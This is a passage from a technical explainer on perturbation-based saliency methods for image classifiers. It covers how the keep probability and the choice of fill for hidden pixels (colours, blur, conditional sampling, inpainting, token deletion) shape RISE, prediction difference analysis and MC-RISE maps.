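This shortcut gives the wrong attributions. In the three-region example, it gives the face 0.67 instead of 0.60 and the wall 0.27 instead of 0. The error arises because the regions are independent only within a single p. Across the whole collection of masks, one that keeps the wall is more likely to have had a high p, and so is more likely to keep the face and the body as well. Some of their effect is then attributed to the wall.

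The failure has a general reason. Barceló, Cominetti and Morgado (2025), in *When is the Computation of a Feature Attribution Method Tractable?*, study *Bernoulli indices*, which measure the average effect of adding a feature when each other feature i is present independently with its own fixed probability θᵢ. They prove that every such index is the difference between two expected values of the model's output, one with the feature fixed at its actual value and one with the feature drawn at random. In both, every other feature keeps its actual value with probability θᵢ and otherwise takes a random one, which is random masking with random replacements. Banzhaf values and weighted Banzhaf values (which they call binomial) are Bernoulli indices, but Shapley values are not. For an index that depends only on the number of features present, their general method needs 2n expected values instead of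 two.

At every p, Δ is exactly a difference of two averages over a single random draw of subsets. *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) seems to contradict this, since its main text states that, among data values, only the Banzhaf value can be such a difference. The paper assigns values to training examples instead of pixels, and f(T) is the accuracy of a model trained on the set T. It considers the family of *semivalues*, which average the added effects with weights that depend only on the size of the background. Weighted Banzhaf values also belong to this family.

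The proof in their appendix resolves the conflict. Let ω_k be the weight that a semivalue gives to each background of k regions, and suppose that some way of drawing sets does turn the value into a difference of two averages. Take a set S of k regions that contains region j but not region i. There are two ways to work out the chance of drawing S. For i, S is a background of size k, so the chance is P[i hidden] × ω_k. For j, S is j itself plus a background of size k−1, so the chance is P[j kept] × ω_(k−1). If every region has the keep probability p, then

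(1−p) ω_k = p ω_(k−1)

and each weight is p/(1−p) times the one before it. The weights must form a geometric sequence. (The appendix attaches the two weights to the wrong conditions, which turns this ratio upside down, but the sequence is geometric either way.)

Shapley values fail this test. With three regions, the weight is 1/3 for the empty background, 1/6 for each background of one region and 1/3 for the background of two, so the weights first halve and then double. Weighted Banzhaf values pass, because their weights p^k (1−p)^(n−1−k) are multiplied by p/(1−p) at each step. Wang and Jia mention the geometric exception in the appendix and add that the Banzhaf value is the only *known* data value that meets it, but the main text omits "known". The argument therefore singles out the whole weighted Banzhaf family, which has one value for each p, and people who value data were already using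 the one with p = 1/2.

Random masking can still give Shapley values if the user makes a separate map for each of several values of p and takes a weighted average of the maps. Only a few maps are needed because Δ is a polynomial in p, and Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard rule for numerical integration, gives the exact average of a polynomial from its values at a few chosen points. For the five interchangeable regions, three maps are enough. With p = 0.113, 0.5 and 0.887 and weights 5/18, 8/18 and 5/18, their average is exactly 1/5.

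Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, use this rule for models built from decision trees and find that eight values of p give results as accurate as the computer's arithmetic allows. Their method computes each Δ exactly from the structure of the tree, which is impossible for a black-box image classifier, so its Δ must be estimated by sampling masks. An image on a 7 × 7 grid could need as many as 25 values of p, since its Δ can be a polynomial of degree 48. In practice a few would probably be enough, because the sampling error would soon be larger than the error from using too few values of p.

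### Saliency misattribution

When p is high, plain RISE maps can highlight irrelevant parts of an image, which Sakowicz calls *saliency misattribution*. Sakowicz demonstrates it on a picture divided into a few large cells, with a dog in the top cell, a cat at the bottom right and nothing of interest at the bottom left. As p rises to 0.9, the saliency of the bottom-left cell in the map for "dog" gets closer to that of the dog's cell. Sakowicz explains that RISE credits a mask's score to everything visible in it, so an irrelevant cell that often appears together with the dog gets some of the credit.

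The identity between the plain map and Δ shows how large the effect is. Since the plain value is E[f] + (1−p)Δ(λ), a relevant pixel stands out from an irrelevant one by only (1−p)Δ(λ). In the three-region example:

| p | Face, plain | Body, plain | Wall, plain | Face minus wall, plain | Face, Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.630 | 0.270 | 0.162 | 0.468 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.550 | 0.450 | 0.300 | 0.60 |
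| 0.9 | 0.870 | 0.830 | 0.802 | 0.068 | 0.68 |

The wall's plain value rises from 26% to 92% of the face's, while the difference in Δ between the face and the wall (face minus wall) grows from 0.52 to 0.68. The factor 1−p accounts for all of the contrast lost in the plain values.

These are exact averages over all masks, so the gap of 0.068 remains even with infinitely many masks. This corrects the claim in Sakowicz's thesis that misattribution cannot be avoided in random sampling but diminishes as the number of samples approaches infinity. More masks do reduce a different error, which arises when an irrelevant cell happens to appear with the dog more often in a small sample than chance predicts.

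Debiasing with independent masks is enough to avoid the effect at any p. Avoiding it doesn't require knowing in advance where the salient features are, contrary to what the thesis suggests.

The identity also explains why the cat's cell was different. Its Δ for "dog" is negative because a visible cat shifts softmax probability away from "dog", so its plain value lies below E[f]. Sakowicz observes that neutral regions are the most prone to misattribution. Their plain value equals E[f], however high that is.

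### Low, middle or high p

Sakowicz recommends keeping between 20% and 50% of the image visible, and reports in the thesis that RISE has trouble locating the salient features when more is visible. When less is visible, the maps converge slowly, vary more between runs, and do worse on a test that restores the most salient pixels first and measures how fast the score recovers. Accuracy in the pointing game does not suffer.

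This experience is useful, but the evidence is limited. It comes from a parameter search on a small set of images, and a second experiment, which tried only p = 0.25 and p = 0.5, did not show the same trend. High p also looks worse partly because these were plain maps, and the factor 1−p reduces their contrast. Debiasing would correct the contrast but would not remove the hole in the bull mastiff's face.

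A low p is suited to measuring what a region shows by itself. It brings out redundant evidence, such as the small region that was enough in the picture of seals, but misses evidence that matters only in combination with other regions. It also relies on the classifier's scores for images that consist mostly of replacement values, which may be unlike anything in the training data.

A high p suits the question of how much the actual prediction would drop if part of the image were hidden. The masked images stay close to the photograph, where the additive approximation is most accurate. But like occlusion, a high p handles redundant evidence poorly. Sakowicz found that maps from separate runs agree sooner at high p, but this faster convergence is not a reason to choose it. As Sakowicz points out, at p = 1 the first mask already produces the final map, which contains no information about location.

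Two properties favor p = 1/2. The first is that when two regions are merged, the new region's value is the sum of the two old values. In the three-region example, a single region made of face and body has the value 0.8, since revealing it always raises the score from 0.1 to 0.9. The separate values add up to 0.64 at p = 0.1, 0.8 at p = 0.5 and 0.96 at p = 0.9. Only p = 1/2 always keeps the total the same whether the two regions are separate or merged. This does not generally extend to merging three or more regions at once.

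The other argument for p = 1/2 is robustness. Wang and Jia measure this by the smallest error in the scores that can make two clearly different items swap places in the ranking. No semivalue tolerates a larger error than the Banzhaf value. Errors do the most damage on the backgrounds with the most weight, and at p = 1/2 all backgrounds have equal weight. In one test, they retrained a network five times and compared the rankings of 20 training images. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.856 for Banzhaf values, 0.038 for Shapley values and 0.001 for leaving out one image at a time, the counterpart of occlusion.

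Those errors came from the randomness of training. A trained classifier normally returns the same score for the same masked image, so a pixel map has no such noise. The result applies to pixel maps to the extent that the classifier's scores are erratic for particular masks, and none of these papers measured that for images.

Soft masks complicate the choice because dimmed pixels still carry information. Sakowicz darkened 50 ImageNet photographs evenly and found that 40% of the original brightness was enough for the classifier to rank the correct class first again in 90% of cases. A blurred mask with a nominal p of 0.5 may therefore show the classifier much more than half of the image.

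For a single map, p = 0.5 is a sensible default. If the budget allows two, maps at p = 0.25 and p = 0.75 are more informative, because their difference shows which regions have an effect that depends on what else is visible. In the three-region example, the values for the face and the body both rise by 0.10 between the two maps, which reveals their joint effect, and the value for the wall stays at 0. The comparison is most useful for a score that is 1 when exactly one of two regions is visible. For that score, Δ = 1 − 2p, so both regions have a value of 0 at p = 0.5, but 0.5 at p = 0.25 and −0.5 at p = 0.75.

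## Choosing what replaces hidden pixels

Hiding a pixel λ replaces its original value X(λ) with R(λ), and Δ(λ) measures how far the score falls on average. A pixel's importance is therefore defined only relative to a particular replacement.

Take a pixel of brightness 200, and suppose the score rises by 0.002 for every step of brightness there, whatever the rest of the image looks like. Then Δ(λ) = 0.002 × (200 − R(λ)) at every keep probability:

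| Replacement | Brightness | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 0.400 |
| Mid-grey | 127 | 0.146 |
| Same as the original | 200 | 0 |
| White | 255 | −0.110 |

All four values are correct. The pixel supports the class when compared with black and counts against it when compared with white. The zero holds for any classifier because hiding a pixel changes nothing if the replacement equals the original, so Δ is exactly 0 under independent masking. With a black replacement, the black sheep that looked like a cow to ResNet50 would barely change when hidden, and the map for "cow" could miss it.

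The replacement also matters indirectly, because it fills the hidden part of the surroundings. At p = 0.5, about half of every image the classifier scores consists of R.

### Fixed colours

The usual fixed choices are black, mid-grey and the average colour of the training images. They are easy to mix up because most classifiers preprocess an image before the first layer. ResNet-50, for example, subtracts the average colour of its training images. RISE multiplies the mask by the preprocessed image, so a zero in its masked image stands for the average colour, as Brunke and colleagues point out. A program that multiplies before the subtraction makes the hidden pixels black instead. Both programs implement X⊙M, but their maps can differ.

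The usual argument for such colours is that they are neutral, meaning that a blank image of that colour gives every class a probability near 0. This is a weak test because it covers only the fully hidden image, which random masking almost never produces on a fine grid. Even if a classifier gives every class a probability near 0 on a plain grey image, grey squares scattered over a photograph may still affect its output.

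A flat colour also leaves the outline of the hidden region visible. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) tried eight fixed fills with LIME on a picture of a band-aid. LIME hides irregular segments of similar pixels and by default fills each with its own mean colour, which hardly changes a nearly uniform segment. The other fills included black, the mean colour of the whole image and the mean colour of the neighbouring segments. The band-aid did not rank first in any of the eight maps. They chose the picture because default LIME fails on it, so the example shows that all eight fills can fail on the same picture, but not how often this happens.

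### Blur

Replacing hidden pixels with a blurred copy of the image keeps colours and broad shapes but removes fine detail, so Δ measures the effect of the detail. A smooth patch of sky gets a value near 0 even if the classifier relies heavily on its blue, because the blurred sky is just as blue.

Earlier studies used Gaussian blurs with standard deviations of 3 and 5 pixels. Brunke and colleagues warn that a whole image blurred this lightly can still get a probability well above 0 for its class. They use 10 pixels, which brings the probability close to 0. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, also set 10 pixels, yet they could still roughly recognise what fully blurred images showed. This may be because their filter covered only 21 × 21 pixels, which cuts the Gaussian off at one standard deviation and leaves an effective standard deviation of about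 5.6 pixels. It is safer to state the filter size along with the standard deviation.

### The same image with five replacements

Brunke and colleagues tested how much the choice of replacement matters for RISE. They made maps for ResNet-50's top class on ImageNet photographs, using five replacements: black, mid-grey (127), white, the average training colour, and a copy of the image blurred with a standard deviation of 10. Each map used 16,384 masks, and they kept only images for which independent runs had produced nearly the same map.

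They show four images for which two replacements produce different maps. In one, the replacement changes how many people are highlighted. In another, the highlight moves from a bird's left wing to its feet. Sampling error is an unlikely cause, given how they selected the images. Debiasing would not have removed the differences, because they rescaled every map to run from 0 to 1, which makes the plain and debiased maps identical.

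The choice of replacement also affected their comparison of RISE with Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method. They tested both maps with a form of the deletion test. For a picture of a flamingo, switching between the average colour and the blurred copy changed which method did better.

Brunke and colleagues seem to go too far in concluding that current perturbation methods are unreliable and should not be used in practice. Four selected examples do not show how often maps disagree, and some disagreement is expected, since each replacement defines a different Δ. The experiment does show that a RISE map is incomplete unless its replacement is stated.

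### Missingness bias

Some disagreement arises because a classifier can respond to the holes themselves, a problem Jain and colleagues call *missingness bias*. They compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, on 10,000 ImageNet images. They removed 16 × 16-pixel patches from the images in random order, most salient first, or least salient first. They blacked out the removed patches for ResNet-50 but left them out of the input to ViT-S, which can process an image with patches missing.

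With half of each image blacked out at random, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as maze, carton and crossword puzzle, which a grid of black squares resembles. With only a quarter of the image blacked out, most of its predictions already bore little relation to the picture, as measured by the distance between class names in a dictionary of word meanings. Its predictions also changed quickly when the least salient patches were removed first, so the loss of evidence cannot be the main cause of these changes. ViT-S mostly kept its original prediction or moved to a related class.

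Other fills did not solve the problem. The average colour, one random colour per image and a random colour per pixel all gave results close to those for black. Blur reduced the bias but did not remove it. Very large patches also reduced it. This is somewhat reassuring for RISE, which uses a 7 × 7 grid of soft-edged cells, each 32 pixels wide, but these experiments did not measure the bias for RISE masks.

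In the three-region example, suppose the bias lowers the probability of "dog" by a further 0.03 for each hidden region, because the holes push the classifier towards "crossword puzzle". Every Δ then rises by 0.03, to 0.63 for the face, 0.23 for the body and 0.03 for the wall. Debiasing cannot remove the wall's 0.03, because hiding the wall does lower the score. The regions keep their order because the penalty is the same for each, but a penalty that depends on the shape or position of the holes could change the order.

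Jain and colleagues found that the fill colour had a large effect on explanations. They ran LIME with eight fill colours, the corners of the RGB colour cube, and compared the top-ranked patches for all 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, explanations made with different colours agreed hardly more than random explanations would. Sampling error may have added to the disagreement, because LIME scored 196 patches from 1,000 perturbed images for each explanation.

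They then hid the top-ranked patches and counted how many predictions flipped. On ResNet-50, the network's own explanations did no better than random ones or those made for another network. On ViT-S, however, the network's own explanations flipped predictions fastest.

Retraining ResNet-50 on images with half of the patches blacked out largely fixed the problem that blacked-out patches caused. But retraining changes the network, so an attribution map of the retrained network may not describe the original.

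### Correcting the outputs instead

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, also found the bias in a vision transformer when they blacked out pixels. The network correctly found a tumour in a brain scan, but blacking out irrelevant parts of the scan changed its answer to "healthy", even though the tumour was still visible. An attribution map for "tumour" would then show the irrelevant tissue as evidence for a tumour, and a map for "healthy" would show the same tissue as evidence against "healthy".

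They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on masked images (m_c) and on complete ones (n_c), with the Kullback–Leibler divergence

Σ_c m_c ln(m_c / n_c)

The KL divergence between the class frequencies a model predicts on masked and complete images is 0 if the frequencies match. If a model calls half of the complete scans healthy but 90% of the masked ones, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37. A value of 0 does not guarantee good predictions, because errors in opposite directions can cancel and leave the frequencies unchanged.

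Their remedy, MCal, leaves the network unchanged and replaces its logit vector z with Wz + b. The matrix W and vector b are fitted so that the corrected prediction on a masked image matches the original prediction on the complete image. They recommend fitting a separate correction for each fraction of features hidden. On medical images, text and tables, MCal often matched or beat retraining, while filling in average values gave inconsistent results.

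Since Δ is linear in the score, the corrected logit map for class c is Σ_j W_cj Δ_j(λ), a weighted sum of the maps for all classes j, and the constant b drops out. A bias that only adds a fixed amount to the "healthy" logit of every masked image therefore doesn't affect the logit map, though it does affect a map of probabilities because the softmax is not linear. A shift that grows with the hidden area affects both. One drawback of the correction is that the corrected map partly explains the correction itself, because the fitting target is the original prediction even when the mask hides the tumour.

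### Prediction difference analysis

One can fill the hidden pixels with many plausible contents and average the predictions, instead of looking for one neutral colour. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko's 2008 method does this for one feature at a time. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017) adapted it to images in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* and called the result *prediction difference analysis*.

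The aim is the prediction for the case where part of the image is unknown. Write w for the unknown part, x_w for its content and x_rest for everything else. Then

f(w unknown) = Σ P[x_w | x_rest] f(x_w, x_rest)

where the sum runs over all possible contents of w. Each content counts in proportion to how likely it is, given the rest of the image. Nobody knows this distribution for photographs, so the method needs an approximation.

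*Marginal sampling* draws replacement pixels from P[x_w], ignoring the rest of the image. Zintgraf and colleagues do this by copying the patch at the same location from other images. The patch looks natural on its own but usually clashes with its surroundings.

*Conditional sampling* takes the surrounding pixels into account. Zintgraf and colleagues assume that a pixel depends mostly on its near neighbours, and that this dependence is the same everywhere in the image. So they place the unknown patch of k × k pixels inside a larger patch of l × l pixels and condition only on the ring between them. With k = 10 and l = 14, the ring is two pixels wide and contains 96 pixels, or 288 colour values.

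The distribution itself is a multivariate Gaussian. Zintgraf, Cohen and Welling (2016), in *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks*, an earlier version of the paper, estimated its mean μ and covariance Σ from about 25,000 ImageNet patches. By the standard formulas, the content of w given the ring r is again Gaussian, with

mean = μ_w + Σ_wr Σ_rr⁻¹ (x_r − μ_r)

covariance = Σ_ww − Σ_wr Σ_rr⁻¹ Σ_rw

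where Σ_wr holds the covariances between the values in w and those in r. The covariance is the same for every window and needs computing only once. The mean follows the colours of the ring, so a hole in a blue sky gets a bluish fill.

The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Set a relevance total and a counter to 0 for every pixel.
2. Take a window w of k × k pixels and the larger patch around it.
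3. Draw S contents for w, insert each into the image, and run the classifier.
4. Average the S probabilities.
5. Subtract the log₂ odds of this average from the log₂ odds of the original prediction, where the odds of a probability u are u/(1−u).
6. Add the result to the total of every pixel in w, and add 1 to their counters.
7. Repeat for every position of the window, one pixel apart, and finally divide each total by its counter.

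A small correction in step 5 keeps probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 from producing infinite odds. Zintgraf and colleagues used S = 10 samples because using more made no significant difference.

Overlapping windows smooth and blur the map. Away from the border, each pixel lies in 100 windows and shares 90 of them with the pixel beside it. If a single pixel were responsible for the whole effect, its neighbour would get 90% of its value, and a pixel five steps to the side would get half. Zintgraf and colleagues also tried k = 1 and were surprised that replacing one pixel had a measurable effect, but the signs in these maps were hard to interpret.

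This takes a lot of computation. A 224 × 224 image has 215 × 215 = 46,225 window positions, so drawing ten samples at each one takes 462,250 runs of the classifier, compared with 8,000 for a standard RISE map of ResNet-50. In 2017, processing an image took on average 20 minutes with AlexNet, 30 with GoogLeNet and 70 with VGG, all convolutional networks.

### Where it fits, and why log odds do not

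In random masking, the mask varies and the replacement is usually fixed. Prediction difference analysis has it the other way round. Every pixel outside the window stays visible, and only the replacement is random. The average score with w kept is just f(X), so the kept-minus-hidden difference is

f(X) − E[f(X with w replaced)]

where the expectation runs over the replacements. This is occlusion, the limit of random masking as p approaches 1, with a random patch instead of a grey one. Like occlusion, it handles redundant evidence poorly.

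The score Zintgraf and colleagues report is a different quantity because log odds are not linear in probability. Suppose two replacements give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. The algorithm averages these to 0.7, which has log₂ odds of 1.22. Averaging their individual log₂ odds, 3.17 and 0, would give 1.58. If the original prediction was 0.95, with log₂ odds of 4.25, the window's score is 3.03, whereas averaging the log odds would give 2.66.

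So only the raw difference, here 0.95 − 0.7 = 0.25, is a difference of expected probabilities. A difference in log odds would also be a difference of expectations if the score were defined as the log odds and computed before averaging. Zintgraf and colleagues do use the raw difference for logits and internal units.

The choice can change which pixels stand out. A fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.98 lowers the log₂ odds by 1.01, while a fall from 0.50 to 0.49 lowers them by only 0.06.

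### Should neighbours fill the hole?

The main argument for conditional sampling is that it keeps the images more realistic. If a classifier's training images never include a patch of street in the middle of the sky, its response to such an image may reveal little about how it handles real skies. Judging by eye on a small set of images, Zintgraf and colleagues found that conditional maps concentrated more on the object.

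The drawback of conditional sampling is that a pixel gets a high value only if the classifier uses it and its neighbours do not predict it. In a picture of a saxophone, marginal sampling gave high values to pixels that were easy to predict from their neighbours. Zintgraf and colleagues say this gives those pixels too much importance, but the high values are accurate if the classifier relies on those pixels.

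A made-up example shows the conflict. In every natural image, regions A and B are either both white or both black, and the two colors are equally common. The classifier returns 1 if A is white and 0 if A is black, regardless of B. In the image to be explained, both regions are white.

| Replacement | A, rest visible | B, rest visible | A, random masks at p = 0.5 | B, random masks at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
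| Black | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sampled from other images | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Sampled given the visible part | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If only A is hidden, conditional sampling always fills it with white, because A's colour can be inferred from B. Hiding A then changes nothing, so A gets an attribution of 0 despite being the only region the classifier uses. Under random masks, information is lost only when both regions are hidden, so A and B get equal attributions, although the classifier ignores B.

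The rule that an irrelevant pixel gets zero applies only when the score stays the same if only λ switches. In the last row, hiding B changes what the sampler puts into A, so the rule does not apply. The debiased weights still give the correct difference of two averages, because each mask has one expected score.

Researchers disagree about which behaviour is better. *InstaSHAP* (2025) reviews fixed, marginal and conditional removal as the three main options, and its fast method for computing Shapley values uses the conditional version throughout. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that marginal sampling isolates the model's response to particular features but often produces impossible combinations. Analysts in its study found the variant that samples every missing feature independently the clearest, even though it is the least realistic. Clarity has some value in an explanation, though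 it doesn't prove that the explanation is accurate.

The purpose of the attribution can determine which replacement to use. Sampling from other images or using a fixed fill is better for finding which pixels the classifier responds to, for instance when checking for an unwanted shortcut, because neither method can assign credit to pixels that the classifier ignores. Conditional sampling is suited to finding which parts of the image carry information about the prediction that the rest does not.

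### Generated fill-in

The Gaussian sampler requires a ring of visible pixels around each hole, but random masks hide half of the image in scattered pieces, so filling them in requires a generator that can complete an image from whatever is left. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) uses such a generator. Its method searches for the best keep probability for each pixel instead of averaging over random masks, but it builds the masked images in the same way.

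One study compared six fills: the average colour, blur, random noise, the average of nearby visible pixels, and two neural networks trained to complete images. On 1,971 ImageNet images, the smallest share of the highlighted area fell outside the box drawn around the object when the fill came from the stronger network, a generative adversarial network. This favours generated fills if the classifier relies on the object, but if it uses the background, a map that stays inside the box is wrong.

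Newer generators produce much more realistic images. Lindl and colleagues use LaMa, a fast inpainting network from 2022, in LIME and call the result LILI. They used the Fréchet inception distance, which compares a classifier's activations on two sets of images, to measure how far the perturbed images were from real ones (lower is closer). LaMa scored 6.7. Filling each segment with its mean colour scored 30.5, and DeepFill, the generator in an earlier version of LIME, scored 56.5, so a weak generator can produce images further from real ones than a flat colour does.

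The improvement in the explanations was smaller. Lindl and colleagues cropped 100 images to the highlighted area and scored each crop by its size and by how well the classifier recognised it, with lower scores being better. The mean score was −1.82 for the best version of LILI and −1.63 for LIME, but scores varied between images by more than this difference. LILI's rankings were slightly less stable between runs than LIME's (0.85 against 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), and each explanation took about 12 seconds, compared with 4 for LIME.

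A generator can also reconstruct the hidden pixels too accurately. In one picture, LaMa rebuilt three hidden rose hips from the traces left at the edge of the mask. The replacement was nearly the same as the original, which pushes the value towards 0, as in the table of brightnesses at the start. Hiding 8 more pixels around each segment stopped LaMa from rebuilding the rose hips, and the classifier's confidence dropped sharply. But the wider holes also cut into neighbouring segments that the mask records as visible, so some of the neighbours' effect can be attributed to the wrong segment.

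Generators also need to see enough of the image. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, to repaint the highlighted patches as the classifier's second-ranked class. It repaints at most 50% of the image, because beyond that the model often just adds another object. Random masking at p = 0.5 hides half the image on average, so generated fills are better suited to a higher keep probability.

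Sometimes the user wants a specific replacement. *IBO* (Afshar, Hashembeiki and colleagues, 2024) trained a diffusion model only on healthy tissue and used it to repaint suspected tumours in microscope images. It used the repainted images to evaluate maps, but the same fill would work inside a random-masking method. Δ would then compare the tissue in the image with healthy tissue, which is probably closer to a pathologist's question than a comparison with grey.

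### Leaving patches out

With a vision transformer, the user can hide pixels without replacing them. The transformer cuts the image into patches, often of 16 × 16 pixels, and turns each into a *token*, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. The later layers accept any number of tokens, so the user can delete those of the hidden patches, and the rest keep their positions. Δ then compares the model's average output with a patch present and with it deleted. The choice among the eight fill colours in LIME no longer matters.

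Jain and colleagues removed patches from ViT-S by deleting their tokens. ViT-S also coped better than ResNet-50 when they blacked out the pixels instead, so part of its advantage came from the architecture, but deleting tokens worked better still. A transformer trained on complete images might still respond oddly to missing tokens. Retraining ViT-S with half of its tokens missing hardly changed its behaviour, which suggests the problem is minor, at least for that network.

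The experiments of Jain and colleagues support the claim that deleting tokens substantially reduces missingness bias, but not the stronger claim in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) that deletion causes no such bias. *SpurLens* (2025) implements token deletion for Qwen2-VL, Llama 3.2 Vision and LLaVA 1.6, which process both images and text.

The mask has to line up with the image tokens. In Qwen2-VL, each token covers 28 × 28 pixels, and *SpurLens* deletes every token that the hidden area touches, so it removes more of the image than the mask specifies. With random masks, this lowers the probability that a token is kept. At p = 0.5, a token that straddles two independent mask cells is kept only a quarter of the time, because both cells must be visible. Drawing the mask directly on the token grid avoids this problem.

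*Identifying Critical Tokens for Accurate Predictions in Transformer-based Medical Imaging Models* (2025) notes that deleting tokens doesn't work for convolutional networks. Deletion also requires access to the network's forward pass, which users of a black-box model do not have.

The average training colour is a reasonable default when paired with a second map that uses a clearly different fill, such as a strong blur. A region that ranks high in both maps is less likely to owe its rank to the fill. Another option is to draw a new replacement for each mask from a set of candidates, which requires no extra classifier runs per mask. The estimate is then the average of Δ over the candidates. However, averaging can hide disagreement between candidates. The pixel of brightness 200 gets 0.145 from an equal mix of black and white, even though the two replacements give it opposite signs.

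## Masking with random colours

Averaging over several fill colours can hide differences in their effects on the score. MC-RISE (Multi-Color RISE) also uses several colours in one run but makes a separate map for each. The map for red shows how much the score changes, on average, when red covers a pixel. Hatakeyama and colleagues designed the method for tasks in which colour carries meaning, such as reading road signs.

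### How MC-RISE paints an image

The user picks K colours. Hatakeyama and colleagues mostly use five: pure red, green, blue, white and black. MC-RISE draws each mask on a coarse grid. It hides each cell with probability q and gives each hidden cell one of the K colours, all equally likely, so neighbouring cells can have different colours. It then enlarges the grid to the size of the image, shifts it by a random distance of up to one cell, and paints the colours over the image.

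Let M(λ,k) be 1 if the mask paints pixel λ in colour k, and 0 otherwise. As before, M(λ) is 1 if the mask keeps the pixel. Exactly one of these K+1 numbers is 1, so M(λ) = 1 − Σ_k M(λ,k). The masked image at λ is

M(λ) X(λ) + Σ_k M(λ,k) c_k

where c_k is the RGB value of colour k, for instance (255, 0, 0) for red. Because these values are on the usual scale from 0 to 255, the painting has to come before any preprocessing.

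The enlargement blends neighbouring cells, which turns the zeros and ones near a border into fractions that still sum to 1. A pixel halfway between a red cell and a green one has the value (128, 128, 0), a dark yellow that is not one of the five colours. The derivation below assumes no blending.

### Where the weights come from

The attribution of colour k at pixel λ is

V(λ,k) = E[f | λ painted in colour k] − E[f | λ kept]

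Hatakeyama, Sakuma and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material for “Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models”*, derive its estimator by the same steps as for debiased RISE. The mask hides λ with chance q, and a hidden pixel gets colour k with chance 1/K, so

P[M(λ,k)=1] = q/K

With q/K in place of p, the earlier derivation gives the average score with λ painted in colour k:

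E[f | M(λ,k)=1] = Σₘ (K m(λ,k)/q) f(m) P[M=m]

The average over the masks that keep λ is the plain RISE map, whose weight is m(λ)/(1−q). Subtracting one weight from the other gives

V(λ,k) = Σₘ (K m(λ,k)/q − m(λ)/(1−q)) f(m) P[M=m]

and the estimate from N sampled masks is

(1/N) Σᵢ (K Mᵢ(λ,k)/q − Mᵢ(λ)/(1−q)) fᵢ

With q = 0.5 and K = 5, a mask that paints λ in colour k has weight 10, and a mask that keeps λ has weight −2. A mask that paints λ in another colour belongs to neither average and has weight 0. The average weight is (q/K)(K/q) − (1−q)/(1−q) = 0, as in debiased RISE.

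Take an image in which only one region matters, and two colours, red and blue. The score is 0.9 if the region is visible, 0.8 if it is red and 0.1 if it is blue. Suppose that q = 0.5 and that eight masks happen to split exactly as expected: four keep the region, two paint it red and two paint it blue. The weights are 4 for the colour in question and −2 for a kept region, which gives

red: (4 × 2 × 0.8 − 2 × 4 × 0.9)/8 = −0.1

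blue: (4 × 2 × 0.1 − 2 × 4 × 0.9)/8 = −0.8

These are the correct differences, 0.8 − 0.9 and 0.1 − 0.9.

An MC-RISE map has the opposite sign to a debiased RISE map. In a debiased RISE map, a positive value means that showing the pixel raises the score. In an MC-RISE map, a negative value means that painting the pixel lowers the score, so the regions that support the class are negative. With a single colour, M(λ,1) = 1 − M(λ), so the MC-RISE weight is exactly the debiased RISE weight multiplied by −1.

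### What each colour value averages over

If the mask draws its cells independently, the pairing argument for Δ(λ) also applies to V(λ,k). V(λ,k) is then the average effect of painting λ in colour k while everything else stays the same, so an irrelevant pixel gets 0 in every colour map.

Political scientists have used the same design for years in *conjoint experiments*. They show people made-up candidates with randomly chosen attributes, such as age, party and gender, and ask whom they would vote for. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon, 2026) describes the usual measure, the average change in a candidate's chance of being chosen when one attribute changes from a reference level to another. When the attributes are randomised independently, this equals the difference between the average outcomes at the two levels. In MC-RISE, each cell is an attribute,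 "kept" is the reference level and the colours are the other levels.

Two of their results also hold for images. First, a regression with one coefficient for every colour in every cell gives the values V(λ,k), even when the true score is not additive. Second, the difference between the values of two colours does not depend on the reference level. In the one-region example, V(red) − V(blue) = 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, the difference between the scores for red and blue.

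Conjoint experiments also show that the estimated effect of one attribute can depend heavily on how the others are distributed. In a study by Ono and Burden, the effect of being a woman was only −0.09 percentage points for congressional candidates. The study gave every combination of attributes the same probability, however unrealistic. De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022), in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, averaged instead over the attributes that members of Congress actually had. Being a woman was then a disadvantage for Republican candidates and an advantage for Democratic ones. In MC-RISE, the colours of the other hidden cells correspond to the other attributes.

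### Unequal colour probabilities

Nothing in the derivation requires the colours to be equally likely. If a hidden cell gets colour k with probability π_k, then P[M(λ,k)=1] = qπ_k, and the weight becomes

M(λ,k)/(qπ_k) − M(λ)/(1−q)

With π_k = 1/K, this is the original formula.

The weights must match the probabilities with which the colours are drawn. In the one-region example with q = 0.5, suppose the user makes 90% of the hidden cells red but leaves the weight for both colours at K/q = 4. On average, the estimate for red is then 4 × 0.45 × 0.8 − 0.9 = 0.54 instead of −0.1, so red appears to raise the class score a lot when it actually lowers it slightly. The estimate for blue is −0.88 instead of −0.8.

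The colour maps also contain the ordinary kept-minus-hidden difference. A hidden pixel has colour k with probability π_k, so its average score is a mixture of the averages for the separate colours:

E[f | λ hidden] = Σ_k π_k E[f | λ painted in colour k]

Subtracting E[f | λ kept] from both sides gives

Σ_k π_k V(λ,k) = E[f | λ hidden] − E[f | λ kept] = −Δ(λ)

The same identity holds between the estimates, because multiplying each colour's weight by π_k and summing over the colours gives (1−M(λ))/q − M(λ)/(1−q), which is the negative of the debiased RISE weight. One MC-RISE run therefore gives K colour maps and a debiased map without running the classifier again.

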